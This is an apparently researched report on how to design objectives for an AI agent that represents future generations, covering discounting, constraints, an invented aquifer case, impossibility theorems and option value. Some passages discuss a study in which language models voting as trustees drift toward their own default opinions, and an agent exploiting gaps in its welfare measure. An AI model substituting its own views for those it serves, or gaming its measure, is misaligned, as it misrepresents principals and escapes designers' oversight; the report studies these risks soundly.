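# Objectives for an AI agent that protects future people's interests

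## The agent's task and a case to test objectives on

A trustee agent is an AI agent that acts for people who cannot instruct or correct it. The clearest example is future people, those not yet born whose lives will be affected by decisions made now. A government that sets the price of groundwater or borrows for a railway is deciding something for them without their participation. Political theorists have proposed human guardians to represent them, and a few countries have tried the idea. *Political Representation of Future Generations* (Zwarthoed, 2018) describes a Commissioner in Israel and an Ombudsman in Hungary. An AI agent could take on part of that work. Its builders must first choose its objective, the rule it uses to rank or rule out actions. The main candidates for that rule give different answers to the same question.

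Most AI agents work for someone they can ask questions. Companies now sell agents that dispute phone bills or book restaurants for a customer, whom the technical literature calls the principal. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), loyalty to the principal means guarding their private information, holding to their stated positions under pressure and refusing requests they did not authorise. Each of these duties depends on what the principal has said or would say if asked. An agent for future people has no such statements or answers to rely on.

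This report uses "trustee" in the sense it has in political theory, not in law. Brown, in *AI and trusteeship*, argues that trust law rules out an AI as trustee because the office depends on discretion and judgement, and that AI should be limited to operational help. A trustee agent could still do most of what follows if it acted as a tool of a human office-holder.

### What the agent might do

In *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?*, Scheuermann and Aristidou (2024) sort the possible roles for an AI system by whether people grant it a right to voice (to offer analysis), a right to decide, or both. A system with only voice is an adviser. It might model how a city's growth would damage nearby ecosystems and leave the decision to people. A system with only the right to decide could manage money, such as by dividing a conservation budget among projects. A system with both rights could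 sit on a board, make proposals and vote.

Negotiation is another possibility. Hauser (2025), in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that old and young people might each employ an AI negotiator to bargain over emissions cuts on one side and pensions and social care on the other. A much older model for the veto is the Tribune of the Plebs in the Roman Republic, which Thompson (2010) discusses in *Representing Future Generations*. The tribunes stood outside ordinary politics, defended a class with no other representation, and could block legislation. Other theorists want a weaker power. In one proposal that Zwarthoed reviews, special representatives could delay a harmful law for two years or until the next election.

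### Why it needs a stated objective

Voters choose their representatives, tell them what they want and watch what they do. Future people can do none of this, and some critics conclude that nobody can represent them. Zwarthoed answers with an old distinction between delegates, who do what their constituents ask, and trustees, who follow a considered judgement about what is good for their constituents. Because future people cannot give instructions, their representative has to be a trustee.

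The unborn also cannot correct the agent after it makes a decision. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, which describes AI agents that rank statements on people's behalf, requires that people can revise what an agent said for them, because the agent may have misunderstood or the person may have changed their mind. A user can complain the same evening about a wrong restaurant booking, but the first complaint about advice to empty a region's groundwater may come sixty years later, from people who can no longer use the water. The Brundtland Report, the United Nations' 1987 text on sustainable development, says that "future generations do not vote; they have no political or financial power".

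Zwarthoed borrows a partial remedy from the political theorist Jane Mansbridge. Where constituents cannot easily punish a bad representative, they can put more effort into choosing one whose aims already match theirs, as people do with judges and nannies. For an AI agent much of that effort has to go into the objective, since living people can read a written rule, argue over it and test it on examples before the agent acts. (Whether a trained model then pursues the rule its designers wrote down is a separate problem.)

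One might instead tell a capable model to use its judgement about people's long-term interests. An experiment by Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, gives a reason for caution. They created profiles of 100 fictional American voters and had four language models vote for them on policy questions. In the delegate condition the model predicted how the person would vote. In the trustee condition it scored, from 0 to 100, how well a "yes" and a "no" would serve that person in each of six five-year periods, and a formula added up the scores:

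$$U(\alpha)=\sum_{t=0}^{5}\alpha^{t}u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the score for period $t$, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later periods count. The option with the higher total got the vote. A second version used just one short-term and one long-term score.

As the long term received more weight, votes on contested issues moved closer to the model's default opinion, which the researchers had recorded by asking it without any voter profile. Agreement with the default rose from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet. Support for more immigration rose from an average of 59% to 92%. The shift was largest for Republican profiles, whose votes on contested issues matched the default 19% of the time in the delegate condition and nearly 62% in the trustee condition.

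Fulay and colleagues also see a benefit, because on five subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, trustee votes mostly moved towards the experts' view. But every model's default view already matched the experts' on those subjects, so the good and bad results may be the same effect, in which a model reasoning about someone's long-term interests drifts towards its own default view. The voters were fictional. The researchers could measure the drift only because they had a delegate's vote to compare with the trustee's. There is no such vote for people who will live in sixty years, so the same drift would go unnoticed.

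Anyone can see $\alpha$ in the formula and object to its value, which is an advantage over an unexplained judgement. The scores are less open to this kind of scrutiny because they come from the model.

### A quantity to maximise, or a constraint

The two basic kinds of objective are maximising a quantity and satisfying a constraint, which is a condition that every permitted action must meet. A maximising agent picks the action $a$ with the highest $f(a)$, where $f(a)$ measures the quantity that $a$ would produce. Under a constraint, the agent may take any action for which some measure $g(a)$ is at or above a fixed floor.

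Thompson holds that present citizens should act as trustees of the democratic process and leave later citizens able to govern themselves. The less demanding version of this theory is a constraint that later citizens must have "at least as much capacity" for collective decisions as citizens have now. In the more demanding version, each generation maximizes its successors' control up to the point where its own starts to shrink, so a constraint still protects the earlier generation. Thompson worries that even this may ask too much of earlier generations, and leaves the choice between the versions open.

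A maximising agent can nearly always choose an action, but it will accept any loss, even one that falls on a single generation, in exchange for a large enough gain in the quantity it maximises. It also needs a measure that covers everything important, because it gives no weight to whatever the measure leaves out. A constraint needs only a floor and a way to tell whether an action breaches it, but it may permit many actions without ranking them, or forbid all of them. It also rules out a small breach that would do a great deal of good.

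The form of objective that suits an agent depends partly on its powers. An agent that manages a fund must choose one allocation from many, so it needs a ranking. An agent with a veto needs to know only which proposals to stop, so a constraint is enough. A negotiator needs a ranking to compare offers and a floor to know when to walk away. Many workable objectives combine a ranking with constraints, maximising something within limits.

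### What people have proposed and tried

Hauser comes closest to asking what should go into the objective, noting that an AI agent has no fairness principles unless someone builds them in. One source Hauser gives for these principles is surveys of what people think machines owe to others. The model for these surveys is a project that collected 40 million decisions about whose life a self-driving car should save, and found some agreement across the world but large differences between cultures. Such surveys are a flawed source for an agent that protects future people, because the respondents would all be alive now, and Hauser cites evidence that people care less about those who are socially distant from them, as future people are.

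The other source is normative. Designers write down what the agent ought to want, regardless of what surveys show. Hauser mentions saving as many lives as possible, raising the quality of life, and giving a healthy planet its own weight alongside human survival. These aims can conflict, and Hauser does not choose among them.

Hauser sees the most promise in an AI that sets the rules for a group instead of playing within them. Koster and colleagues trained such a system to divide a common resource among players, and it sustained cooperation better than rules designed by people. It rewarded players in proportion to their contributions when the resource was small, and moved towards equal shares as the resource grew. All the players belonged to one generation, though, and could respond to the rules they lived under. Hauser's closing questions include how to trade growth today against prosperity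 later.

Scheuermann and Aristidou use "AI voice" to mean AI output that stands in for absent parties. Work on AI voice mostly doesn't address the agent's objective. The conservation fund they describe would score projects by gains in species preservation or habitat quality. Someone has to choose that measure before the agent does anything, and a different measure would lead the fund to support different projects.

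The best-documented trial of the idea is a small one reported in *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025). It tested a tool at a three-day assembly where 19 students deliberated on how to make their campus more sustainable. During a one-hour session, the tool transcribed the discussion, invented three people whom the assembly's decisions might affect, and produced their objections and a question each might ask a panel of experts. The students gave it a mean rating of 6.16 for starting discussion of missing perspectives and 5.42 for the questions, which some found too general. At least two groups adopted questions about costs to small businesses. One student feared that the tool could stifle diverse voices by standing in for them. The students also reported more empathy with people who disagreed with them, but they had been talking to one another all day and there was no comparison group.

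The invented people were mostly local business owners and maintenance staff. The organisers could have invited real ones, who could have corrected the tool's portrayal of them. The trial is therefore evidence that simulating absent people can widen a conversation, but it has almost no bearing on what an agent should pursue for people whom nobody can invite.

EU Policy Lab's *Many futures, many voices* (2026) describes a workshop in which four AI characters played young Europeans of 2040. Participants remarked that it is hard to design policy for people whose values are largely unknown. They also found some of the characters' answers too specific, which is a fair complaint because a fluent character gives definite replies to questions that have no known answer. They had their richest discussions over imaginary objects from the future.

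An agent that speaks for future people doesn't necessarily change what people do. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents a factual climate report, an AI-written letter presented as coming from a person in the future, or one presented as coming from their own future child. Both letters raised concern for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations to an environmental charity. That result might lead people to give an agent a budget or a veto instead of a voice, and its objective would then matter far more.

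### The case

Three facts make the choice of objective hard. Future people do not exist yet, so nobody can consult them, bargain with them or compensate them. Present choices affect who they will be and how many, so a policy that seems to harm them may leave no particular person worse off than they would otherwise have been. And we don't know what they will want beyond some basics such as clean air and water. In a report on democratic institutions and climate change, Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues name the difficulty of determining future people's precise interests as one cause of short-term bias in government.

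An invented case lets us compare objectives on the same facts. A region has 1 million people in each of three generations, 30 years apart. It owns a fund of 100 billion dollars and an aquifer (a body of underground water) that holds 50 units of water. Generation 1 is alive when the trustee agent starts work, and generations 2 and 3 are the future people. The region can follow one of five policies.

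| Policy | Generation 1: yearly consumption per person (thousand dollars) | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Fund left (billion dollars) | Aquifer left (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save hard | 14 | 34 | 50 | 210 | 0 |
| Drain and invest | 20 | 28 | 34 | 165 | 0 |
| Pump half | 19 | 25 | 28 | 130 | 25 |
| Keep | 18 | 21 | 24 | 105 | 50 |
| Drain and spend | 27 | 20 | 16 | 90 | 0 |

The numbers are invented only to make the objectives disagree, and they are not evidence of anything else. For simplicity, the case also fixes the size of each generation in advance and uses consumption as a rough measure of how well people live.

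Two crude rules show how a maximising objective differs from a constraint. An agent that maximises the consumption of generation 3 picks Save hard, which holds generation 1 to 14 thousand dollars a year, the lowest figure in the table. An agent that must only keep every generation at 18 thousand or more rejects Save hard and Drain and spend, but has no reason to prefer any of the three remaining policies.

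Save hard and Drain and invest both empty the aquifer, so the choice between them is about timing. Compared with Drain and invest, Save hard takes 6 thousand dollars a year from each member of generation 1, and gives 6 thousand more to each member of generation 2 and 16 thousand more to each member of generation 3. Compared with Pump half, Drain and invest gives every generation more to consume and leaves 35 billion dollars more in the fund. Its only disadvantage in the table is that it uses the 25 units of water that Pump half leaves in the ground, so an agent will prefer Pump half only if its objective gives that water some weight beyond the consumption and savings already in the table.

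## Maximising projected welfare

Projected welfare is a forecast of how well people's lives will go, added up over people and time. An agent with this objective chooses the action with the largest projected total. Governments do something similar when they appraise railways and flood defences, so most of the theory comes from public economics.

The agent first forecasts what each available action would do to people's lives in every period, then converts those effects into welfare, usually by way of consumption. It weights each possible result by its probability and, if its designers want, by a factor that shrinks with distance in time. Then it adds everything up. The score of an action $a$ is

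$$W(a)=\sum_{s}p(s\mid a)\sum_{t=0}^{T}\frac{N_t\,U(c_{s,t})}{(1+\delta)^{t}}$$

Here $s$ is a possible outcome, and $p(s\mid a)$ is its probability if the agent takes action $a$. The population in year $t$ is $N_t$, each person consumes $c_{s,t}$, and $U$ turns consumption into welfare. The rate of pure time preference, $\delta$, is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. Economists call this formula discounted utilitarianism.

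The usual choice for $U$ has one parameter, $\mu$, which sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If one person consumes twice as much as another, an extra dollar does $2^{\mu}$ times as much good for the poorer one. A high $\mu$ therefore expresses strong aversion to inequality, between generations as well as within them. When $\mu=1$, $U$ is the logarithm, and doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of welfare whether they are rich or poor.

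### The Ramsey rule

Appraisers usually discount money, and the rate for money differs from $\delta$. Suppose consumption per person grows at a rate $g$. A dollar for someone in year $t$ then does less good than a dollar today, because its recipient is richer, and the formula shrinks that smaller good again by $(1+\delta)^t$. Together the two effects reduce the dollar's value at a yearly rate of approximately

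$$r=\delta+\mu g$$

This is the Ramsey rule, after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published the underlying model in 1928. The term $\mu g$ reflects the fact that a dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, not a bias against later people.

In the invented region, the value the agent puts on a later generation's dollar depends heavily on growth. With logarithmic welfare and no time preference, an extra dollar for generation 2 under Drain and invest is worth as much to the agent as 71 cents for generation 1, because generation 2 consumes 28 thousand dollars a year and generation 1 consumes 20 thousand. Under Drain and spend, generation 2 is poorer than generation 1, and the same dollar is worth $1.35. The discount rate for money depends on which policy the region follows, so an agent choosing among the policies has to compute total welfare under each one. For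 the same reason, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the British Treasury, recommends explicit welfare analysis for the largest projects instead of a standard rate.

The best-known dispute over these numbers concerns climate change. The 2006 Stern Review, which Nicholas Stern led for the British government, set $\delta$ at 0.1% and $\mu$ at 1. The 2023 version of DICE, the climate-economy model that William Nordhaus created, uses 1% and 1.5. If consumption grows by 1.5% a year, Stern's values give a discount rate of 1.6% and those in DICE give 3.25%. A million dollars of damage in a hundred years is then equivalent to about 204,000 dollars of damage today with Stern's values and 41,000 with those in DICE. Just over half of the gap between the two rates comes from $\delta$, and the rest comes from $\mu$.

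Stern and Nordhaus also disagreed about where such numbers should come from. Nordhaus and his co-author Lint Barrage chose parameters that roughly reproduce market returns, and Nordhaus has compared this approach to that of a marine biologist, who does not judge the eating habits of fish. Freeman and Groom accept market returns as a check on the parameters but not as their source. A $\delta$ chosen to fit a model to market data also absorbs any errors in the model's treatment of growth, risk or taxes, and unborn people do not trade in markets.

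Stern's $\delta$ of 0.1% a year was an allowance for the chance that humanity dies out. An extinction risk of 0.1% a year means a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century, and 1% a year means 63%. A trustee agent should put that risk in $p(s\mid a)$ instead, because some of its actions may change it. Freeman and Groom make a similar argument for keeping both extinction risk and individual mortality out of $\delta$. Individual mortality is no reason to discount future welfare, because people who die are replaced by others whose welfare counts just as much.

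### How much should later welfare count?

Risk aside, the argument for setting $\delta$ at zero is that if two people are equally well off, when they live is no reason to give one of them less weight. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible".

Kenneth Arrow replied that morality lets people give some priority to themselves and their contemporaries. Partha Dasgupta pointed out that when investment returns are high and the future is long, a very low $\delta$ can require the present generation to save an enormous share of its income for descendants who will be richer anyway. Freeman and Groom illustrate that both zero and positive time preference can have uncomfortable implications. In an economy without growth or risk, an agent with zero time preference doesn't care whether a hospital opens today or in a thousand years, while an agent with a rate of 0.5% is indifferent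 between one hospital today and two in 140 years.

Surveys show that specialists disagree about $\delta$. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 200 experts. Their mean answer was 1.1%, the median was 0.5% and the most common answer was zero. When a 2023 survey asked philosophers the same question, the median was zero. Freeman and Groom ran the latest survey in early 2026. It was open to anyone, but they specifically invited economists and finance scholars. The median was again 0.5%, but it was 0.1% among the respondents they had identified as experts on discounting.

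Experts agree more about the overall discount rate for money. Over three-quarters of those whom Drupp and colleagues surveyed found 2% acceptable. Freeman and Groom also settle on 2% as the risk-free rate for periods up to 30 years. They use the Ramsey formula with $\delta$ at 0.5%, $\mu$ at 1.25 and growth at 1.5%, which gives 2.375%, and subtract half a point because a rare disaster could leave later people poor. They then raise the resulting 1.875% to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, foreign guidance and their survey. An agent that compares whole futures can't rely on this agreement, because it needs $\delta$ and $\mu$ separately and people can agree on 2% while disagreeing about both.

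### The case under three rates

The table lists the total logarithmic welfare of each of the five policies. For Save hard at zero time preference, the total is $\ln 14+\ln 34+\ln 50=10.08$. At a positive rate $\delta$, the agent divides generation 2's term by $(1+\delta)^{30}$ and generation 3's by $(1+\delta)^{60}$.

| Policy | $\delta=0$ | $\delta=1.5\%$ | $\delta=3\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save hard | **10.08** | 6.50 | 4.76 |
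| Drain and invest | 9.85 | **6.57** | 4.97 |
| Pump half | 9.50 | 6.37 | 4.84 |
| Keep | 9.11 | 6.14 | 4.68 |
| Drain and spend | 9.06 | 6.35 | **5.00** |

The agent chooses Save hard when its discount rate on future welfare is zero, Drain and invest at 1.5%, and Drain and spend at 3%. Its choice changes at about 1.0% and 2.7%. It would therefore choose Save hard at the median rate in Drupp and colleagues' survey (0.5%) and Drain and invest at the mean (1.1%).

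Inequality aversion can also change the choice. With $\delta$ at zero, Save hard ranks below Drain and invest once $\mu$ exceeds about 1.6, because generation 1 is the poorest generation under Save hard and a high $\mu$ gives that generation's losses more weight. So a designer who thinks all generations count equally can still reject the policy that requires the largest sacrifice from people alive now.

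No value of $\delta$ or $\mu$ makes the agent choose Pump half or Keep, because the formula includes only consumption. A designer could add the aquifer to $U$ as something people value for its own sake. The agent would still drain it if the extra consumption were large enough, unless $U$ were defined so that no amount of consumption could replace the water.

### When there is no last generation

The case stops after three generations, but an agent for future people has no obvious place to stop. If the agent counted only the first two generations, with no time preference, it would rank Drain and invest above Save hard. If it counts generations without end, most sums are infinite and can't be used to rank the options.

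One might look for a better rule than a simple sum, and two conditions for it seem reasonable. Equal treatment requires that swapping the welfare of two generations leaves a future's score unchanged. The improvement condition, which economists call the Pareto principle, requires a higher score whenever one generation gains and none loses. Peter Diamond reported in 1965 that no complete ranking of endless futures can meet both conditions and also be continuous, meaning that very small changes in everyone's welfare never cause a jump in the ranking. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that, even without continuity, no rule that gives every endless future a number can meet both conditions.

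Their proof is short:

1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 and give one to each generation. For any real number $r$ between 0 and 1, let $x(r)$ be the future in which a generation has welfare 1 if its fraction is below $r$, and 0 otherwise.
2. Let $y(r)$ be the same future with one of the zeros raised to 1. One generation has gained and none has lost, so $y(r)$ must score higher than $x(r)$. This leaves a gap between the two scores.
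3. Take a larger number $q$. Infinitely many fractions lie between $r$ and $q$, so $x(q)$ has infinitely many 1s that $x(r)$ lacks. After at most one swap between two generations, $x(q)$ is at least as good as $y(r)$ for everyone and better for some, so it must score higher than $y(r)$.
4. The gap for $q$ therefore lies entirely above the gap for $r$. Every real number has its own gap and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be as many fractions as real numbers. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are more real numbers.

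A ranking without scores can satisfy both conditions, but William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that nobody can write such a ranking down explicitly, so nobody can program it.

Designers have to accept a compromise. They can let the agent leave some pairs of futures unranked, for instance by preferring one future to another only if its running total of welfare stays ahead from some year on. They can stop counting welfare after a chosen year and accept that the choice of year affects the answer. Or they can stop treating generations equally by setting $\delta$ above zero. Freeman and Groom cite this as one argument for a positive rate.

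Maximising discounted welfare can also leave people in the distant future very poor. Freeman and Groom plot consumption in a model economy that depends on an exhaustible resource. With $\delta$ at either 1% or 3%, consumption on the path with the highest discounted welfare eventually falls below the level the economy could have sustained for ever and then towards zero, and lowering the rate only delays this decline.

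Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a different compromise in 1996. In her terms, a rule makes the present a dictator if events after some date can never reverse its ranking of two futures, as happens under discounting. It makes the future a dictator if the welfare of any finite number of early generations never matters. Her criterion avoids both by adding a term for the very long run:

$$W=\theta\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\frac{U(c_t)}{(1+\delta)^t}+(1-\theta)\lim_{t\to\infty}U(c_t),\qquad 0<\theta<1$$

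The last term is the level at which welfare settles in the long run. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that welfare in the invented region stays at generation 3's level. An agent with a time preference of 3% then switches from "Drain and spend" to "Drain and invest" once the long-run term has a weight of about 4%, and to "Save hard" at about 35%.

The criterion keeps the improvement condition but gives up equal treatment, since early generations still count for more than later ones. It also often has no best plan. An agent that intends to stop depleting a resource one day can usually raise the discounted sum by depleting it for one more year, and the limit does not change as long as the agent eventually stops. The agent has the same reason to wait every year, so designers would have to set the stopping date themselves, because the criterion does not determine one.

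### An agent trained on this objective

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained an AI agent to maximise a group's welfare in a game about a shared resource. Four people draw on a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round the agent gives out shares of the pool. Each player keeps part of their share and returns the rest, which grows by 40% before it goes back into the pool. If the pool falls to zero, it stays there. The agent's reward was the total that the four players kept over 40 rounds, with no discounting.

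The researchers recorded several hundred games with human players and trained neural networks to imitate them. The agent learned by playing against these imitations. Then 640 new participants in 160 groups played the game, with 40 groups under the agent and 40 under each of three fixed rules. One rule shared the pool equally, one gave each player a share in proportion to what that player had just returned, and one mixed the two.

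Equal shares mostly led to collapse, and only 5% of those games lasted all 40 rounds. Under the proportional rule 60% lasted, but never with all four players still receiving a share, because a player who returned nothing once was shut out for good. Under the agent 65% lasted, more than half of them with all four players active. The players kept about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, the best of the fixed rules, and the total was split more equally. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything, was a little over 0.2 against nearly 0.4. The agent also shut players out for returning nothing, but usually let them back in after one to five rounds with a generous offer.

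These results support the method when forecasts are good. The imitation players behaved almost exactly like real ones, so the agent's predictions were still accurate with real people. But in the experiment, the same people went without in early rounds and gained later, whereas under Save hard, generation 1 goes without and generations 2 and 3 gain. The researchers also discarded whatever was left in the pool at the end, so no later group inherited it.

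### The time preference a model already has

A builder may prefer to let a language model judge the long-term effects instead of setting a value for $\delta$. The model will still weigh earlier effects against later ones, and researchers have begun to measure how.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between 1,000 dollars now and a different sum, from 500 to 30,000 dollars, between one and 60 months later. They used the choices to estimate how much delayed money each model treated as equal to 1,000 dollars today. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, $1/(1+kt)$, where $t$ is the delay and $k$ measures impatience. On this curve, value falls quickly at first and slowly later. The hyperbolic curve fitted better as models grew larger, while the constant-rate curve of the welfare formula fitted worse. The researchers left out models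 whose choices formed no consistent curve.

Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models place considerable weight on the future. But hyperbolic discounting also makes an agent change its mind as time passes. An agent might plan to stop pumping in ten years because the later benefit looks worth the wait, then keep pumping when the tenth year comes.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, June 2026) compared language models with people on a standard questionnaire about smaller, sooner and larger, later rewards. The models' value of $k$ was three to eight times lower than the human value of about 0.013. But the questionnaire counts delay in days, so even at an eighth of the human figure, a reward loses over a third of its value in a year. Short-term tests on people give similarly high rates. *The Paradox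 of Doom* (2025) cites a review of experiments that found an average of about 33% a year, against about 5% in models of whole economies. Freeman and Groom reject such figures for public decisions because the figures describe individuals making small choices about their own money.

The models' patience was also unstable. Step-by-step reasoning made one small model more biased towards the present and a slightly larger one more patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues then offered models 20,000 dollars in six months or a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline for the money. When the deadline was one to five years away, the ten-year option would pay out too late, but the small model they studied most closely still chose it about half the time, mainly because of the order in which the options appeared. Of 30 models, only the leading commercial ones avoided this mistake at least 95% of the time. The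 researchers also found internal activity linked to time preference in their main model, and changing it multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. They conclude that developers should control time preference explicitly. For a trustee agent, that means at least writing $\delta$ down and checking the model's forecasts and welfare scores for the same leanings.

### Errors over a century

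Long-range forecasts go wrong, and a small error in a growth rate compounds over decades. Freeman and Groom treat any rate from 1% to 1.75% a year as plausible for long-run consumption growth in Britain. After a hundred years, people would be 2.7 times as rich as today at the lower rate and 5.7 times as rich at the higher one. With $\mu$ at 1.25 and no time preference, a dollar for them is worth 29 cents today at the lower rate and 11 cents at the higher one.

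With logarithmic welfare, if generation 3 turns out a third poorer than forecast under every policy, all five scores fall by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. The ranking can change when an error affects one policy more than another. Save hard relies on the fund growing for 60 years. If generation 3 got 40 thousand dollars a year under Save hard instead of 50, the policy would only tie with Drain and invest, even at zero time preference. An error of less than 0.4 percentage points in yearly growth is enough to cause that shortfall, and Freeman and Groom's plausible range is almost twice as wide.

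Official discount rates have changed as well. From 1969 the British government used 10% for public investment. An agent built then that correctly applied the official rate would have valued a million pounds of benefit in 2029 at about 3,300 pounds. At the rates Freeman and Groom now recommend, the same benefit 60 years away is worth about 196,000 pounds.

One reply is to let the discount rate decline over time. Suppose an adviser thinks the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 4%. A dollar in 100 years is worth 37 cents at the lower rate and 2 cents at the higher, or about 19 cents on average, which corresponds to a single rate of 1.65%. The same averaging gives 2.4% over ten years and 1.2% over 300 years. The dollar's value at the high rate soon falls to almost nothing, so the low rate dominates the average. Geoffrey Heal and Antony Millner have shown that the most patient view similarly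 prevails over long periods when people disagree about $\delta$.

Official guidance already uses discount rates that fall over time. When Freeman and Groom began their review, HM Treasury used 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. Freeman and Groom recommend 3.0%, 2.5% and 2.25% for the same periods. Both schedules include a margin for risk. Their data on British consumption since 1830 justify a decline only if growth might settle into a persistently different pattern, and they stop the schedule at 125 years because the results become too sensitive to small changes in assumptions. For projects that affect several generations, they also want appraisers to publish the undiscounted gains and losses for each period, so that people can discuss fairness separately.

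In the invented region, an agent that gives equal weight to time preferences of 0, 1.5% and 3% scores Drain and invest at 7.13 and Save hard at 7.11. Averaging means the designers don't have to choose a single rate, but it leaves the two policies with almost equal scores. It also doesn't address errors in the consumption forecasts.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes

Multiplying by probability works well for ordinary risks, but it leads to strange choices when the possible gain is enormous. Suppose someone tells the agent that an expensive research project has one chance in a billion of letting civilisation last another trillion generations. With no time preference, the expected gain is a thousand generations of welfare. If each adds about 3 points, as in the table, the project is worth about 3,000 points, against about 10 for everything else the region could do. The agent would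 fund it by making generation 1 almost destitute. Philosophers call this fanaticism. It also leaves the agent open to manipulation, because anyone can claim a larger possible gain.

Positive time preference blocks this argument. At 0.5% a year, an endless series of equally well-off generations counts for only about seven times as much as the first, so one chance in a billion of adding more has almost no value. But it does so by discounting the whole distant future, including the parts nobody doubts. A designer could instead put an upper limit on $U$, or tell the agent to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The designer would have to choose that threshold, though, and a large risk can fall below it if someone divides it into many small ones.

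An agent that ignored small probabilities would neglect projects such as pandemic preparedness, which mainly benefits people in rare disasters, when they have least. Freeman and Groom recommend a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3% for such projects. It is more useful to distinguish probabilities based on evidence, such as the frequency of past epidemics, from made-up numbers. The welfare formula treats both alike, so the designers have to build the distinction into the forecasts.

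### Optimising a flawed measure too hard

An agent that searches widely will find ways to raise its score by exploiting gaps in its welfare measure. In a mild example from the game experiment, Koster and colleagues built a simple rule that copied the agent's habit of sharing more equally once the pool was nearly full. Players earned about as much under the rule as under the agent. After retraining on more data, the agent beat the rule on total earnings but divided them less equally. Players clearly preferred the rule and judged it fairer and easier to understand. The agent's reward counted only earnings, so the extra training improved nothing else that the players cared about.

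Search also magnifies ordinary mistakes, an effect that James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimiser's curse in 2006. If several policies are equally good and the agent's estimate of each contains an independent random error, the agent will usually have overrated the policy with the highest estimate. The expected overestimate is about 1.2 times the typical size of an error with five policies, and about 3.2 times with a thousand. A more inventive agent considers more policies, so it will probably overrate its choice by more. Designers can correct for some of this by pulling uncertain estimates towards the average, if they know roughly how large the errors are.

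Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 that designers limit the optimisation itself. Her "quantilizer" starts from a set of actions that people already regard as normal, each with a probability of being chosen. It ranks them by expected welfare and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. The expected harm from anything the welfare measure misses is then at most $1/q$ times what it would be if the agent drew from the whole normal set. With $q$ at one tenth, the agent gets most of the benefit of choosing well and at most ten times the ordinary expected harm. The guarantee depends on the normal set being safe, and it may be hard to say what is normal for a decision that no government has faced before.

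Limited optimisation doesn't make up for what the measure leaves out. If the region treats its five policies as equally normal and sets $q$ at 40%, a quantilizer with no time preference picks Save hard or Drain and invest with equal probability, and both policies empty the aquifer.

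## Keeping future people's options open

An agent that preserves options keeps choices open for later people without having to know which they will make. This is the objective's main attraction when nobody can predict what they will want. For example, once a region has drained its aquifer, no later generation can decide to keep the water. The welfare formula counts that loss only if the forecast includes people who would have used the water, whereas option preservation protects the choice without such a forecast.

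Economists developed the idea of keeping options open in the 1970s for irreversible decisions. AI researchers have since expressed it in formulas, first to stop robots from breaking things and more recently to protect people's power over their own lives.

### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to permanently develop a piece of wilderness when its value intact is still uncertain. If people will learn more about that value later, preserving the land is worth more than it would seem from a calculation that ignores this learning. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year.

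Suppose that draining the aquifer now is worth 20 in some unit of welfare. Draining it a generation later is worth only 14, because the region goes without the money in the meantime. Keeping the water is worth 40 if it proves vital, which has a probability of 0.3, and otherwise nothing. Keeping it for ever is then worth 0.3 × 40 = 12, so an agent that had to settle everything today would drain. But if the region waits, the next generation will know whether the water is vital. It can keep the water if so and drain it if not, and waiting is worth

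$$0.3\times 40+0.7\times 14=21.8$$

Waiting beats draining now, even though keeping the water for ever (12) and draining it later (14) are each worth less than 20.

Quasi-option value is the gain from delaying an irreversible step because people will learn something in the meantime. If the region waited and learned nothing, its best plan would be to drain a generation later, for a value of 14. Learning raises the value of waiting to 21.8, so the quasi-option value is 7.8. The OECD warns in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that economists use similar names for different quantities. Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that quasi-option value is the value of learning given that the region preserves the water. The "option value" of the investment literature is the net gain from waiting, which here is 21.8 − 20 = 1.8. An appraiser who ignored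 learning would compare 20 for draining now with 14 for waiting, and would choose to drain. Subtracting 7.8 from the value of draining now corrects the mistake, because the resulting 12.2 is less than 14.

The case for waiting fails if the probability that the water is vital is below about 23%, or if the next generation has less than about a 77% chance of finding out in time. The same reasoning can also count against conservation. Money spent on a desalination plant is hard to recover, so a region that may never need one has reason to delay building it. Later economists found that the result is less general when the region can pump any amount instead of all or nothing.

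An agent that maximises expected welfare already accounts for quasi-option value if its model includes what people will learn. It arrives at 21.8 without any extra instruction, but it still needs to know that the water might be worth 40 and how likely that is.

### Menus and duties

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, described choices between menus, meaning sets of things from which someone will later pick one. A person with a preference for flexibility regards a menu as at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it. Kreps showed that such a person acts as if uncertain about their own future tastes. The economist Sadowski writes the value of a menu $A$ as

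$$V(A)=\sum_{s}\pi(s)\max_{x\in A}u_s(x)$$

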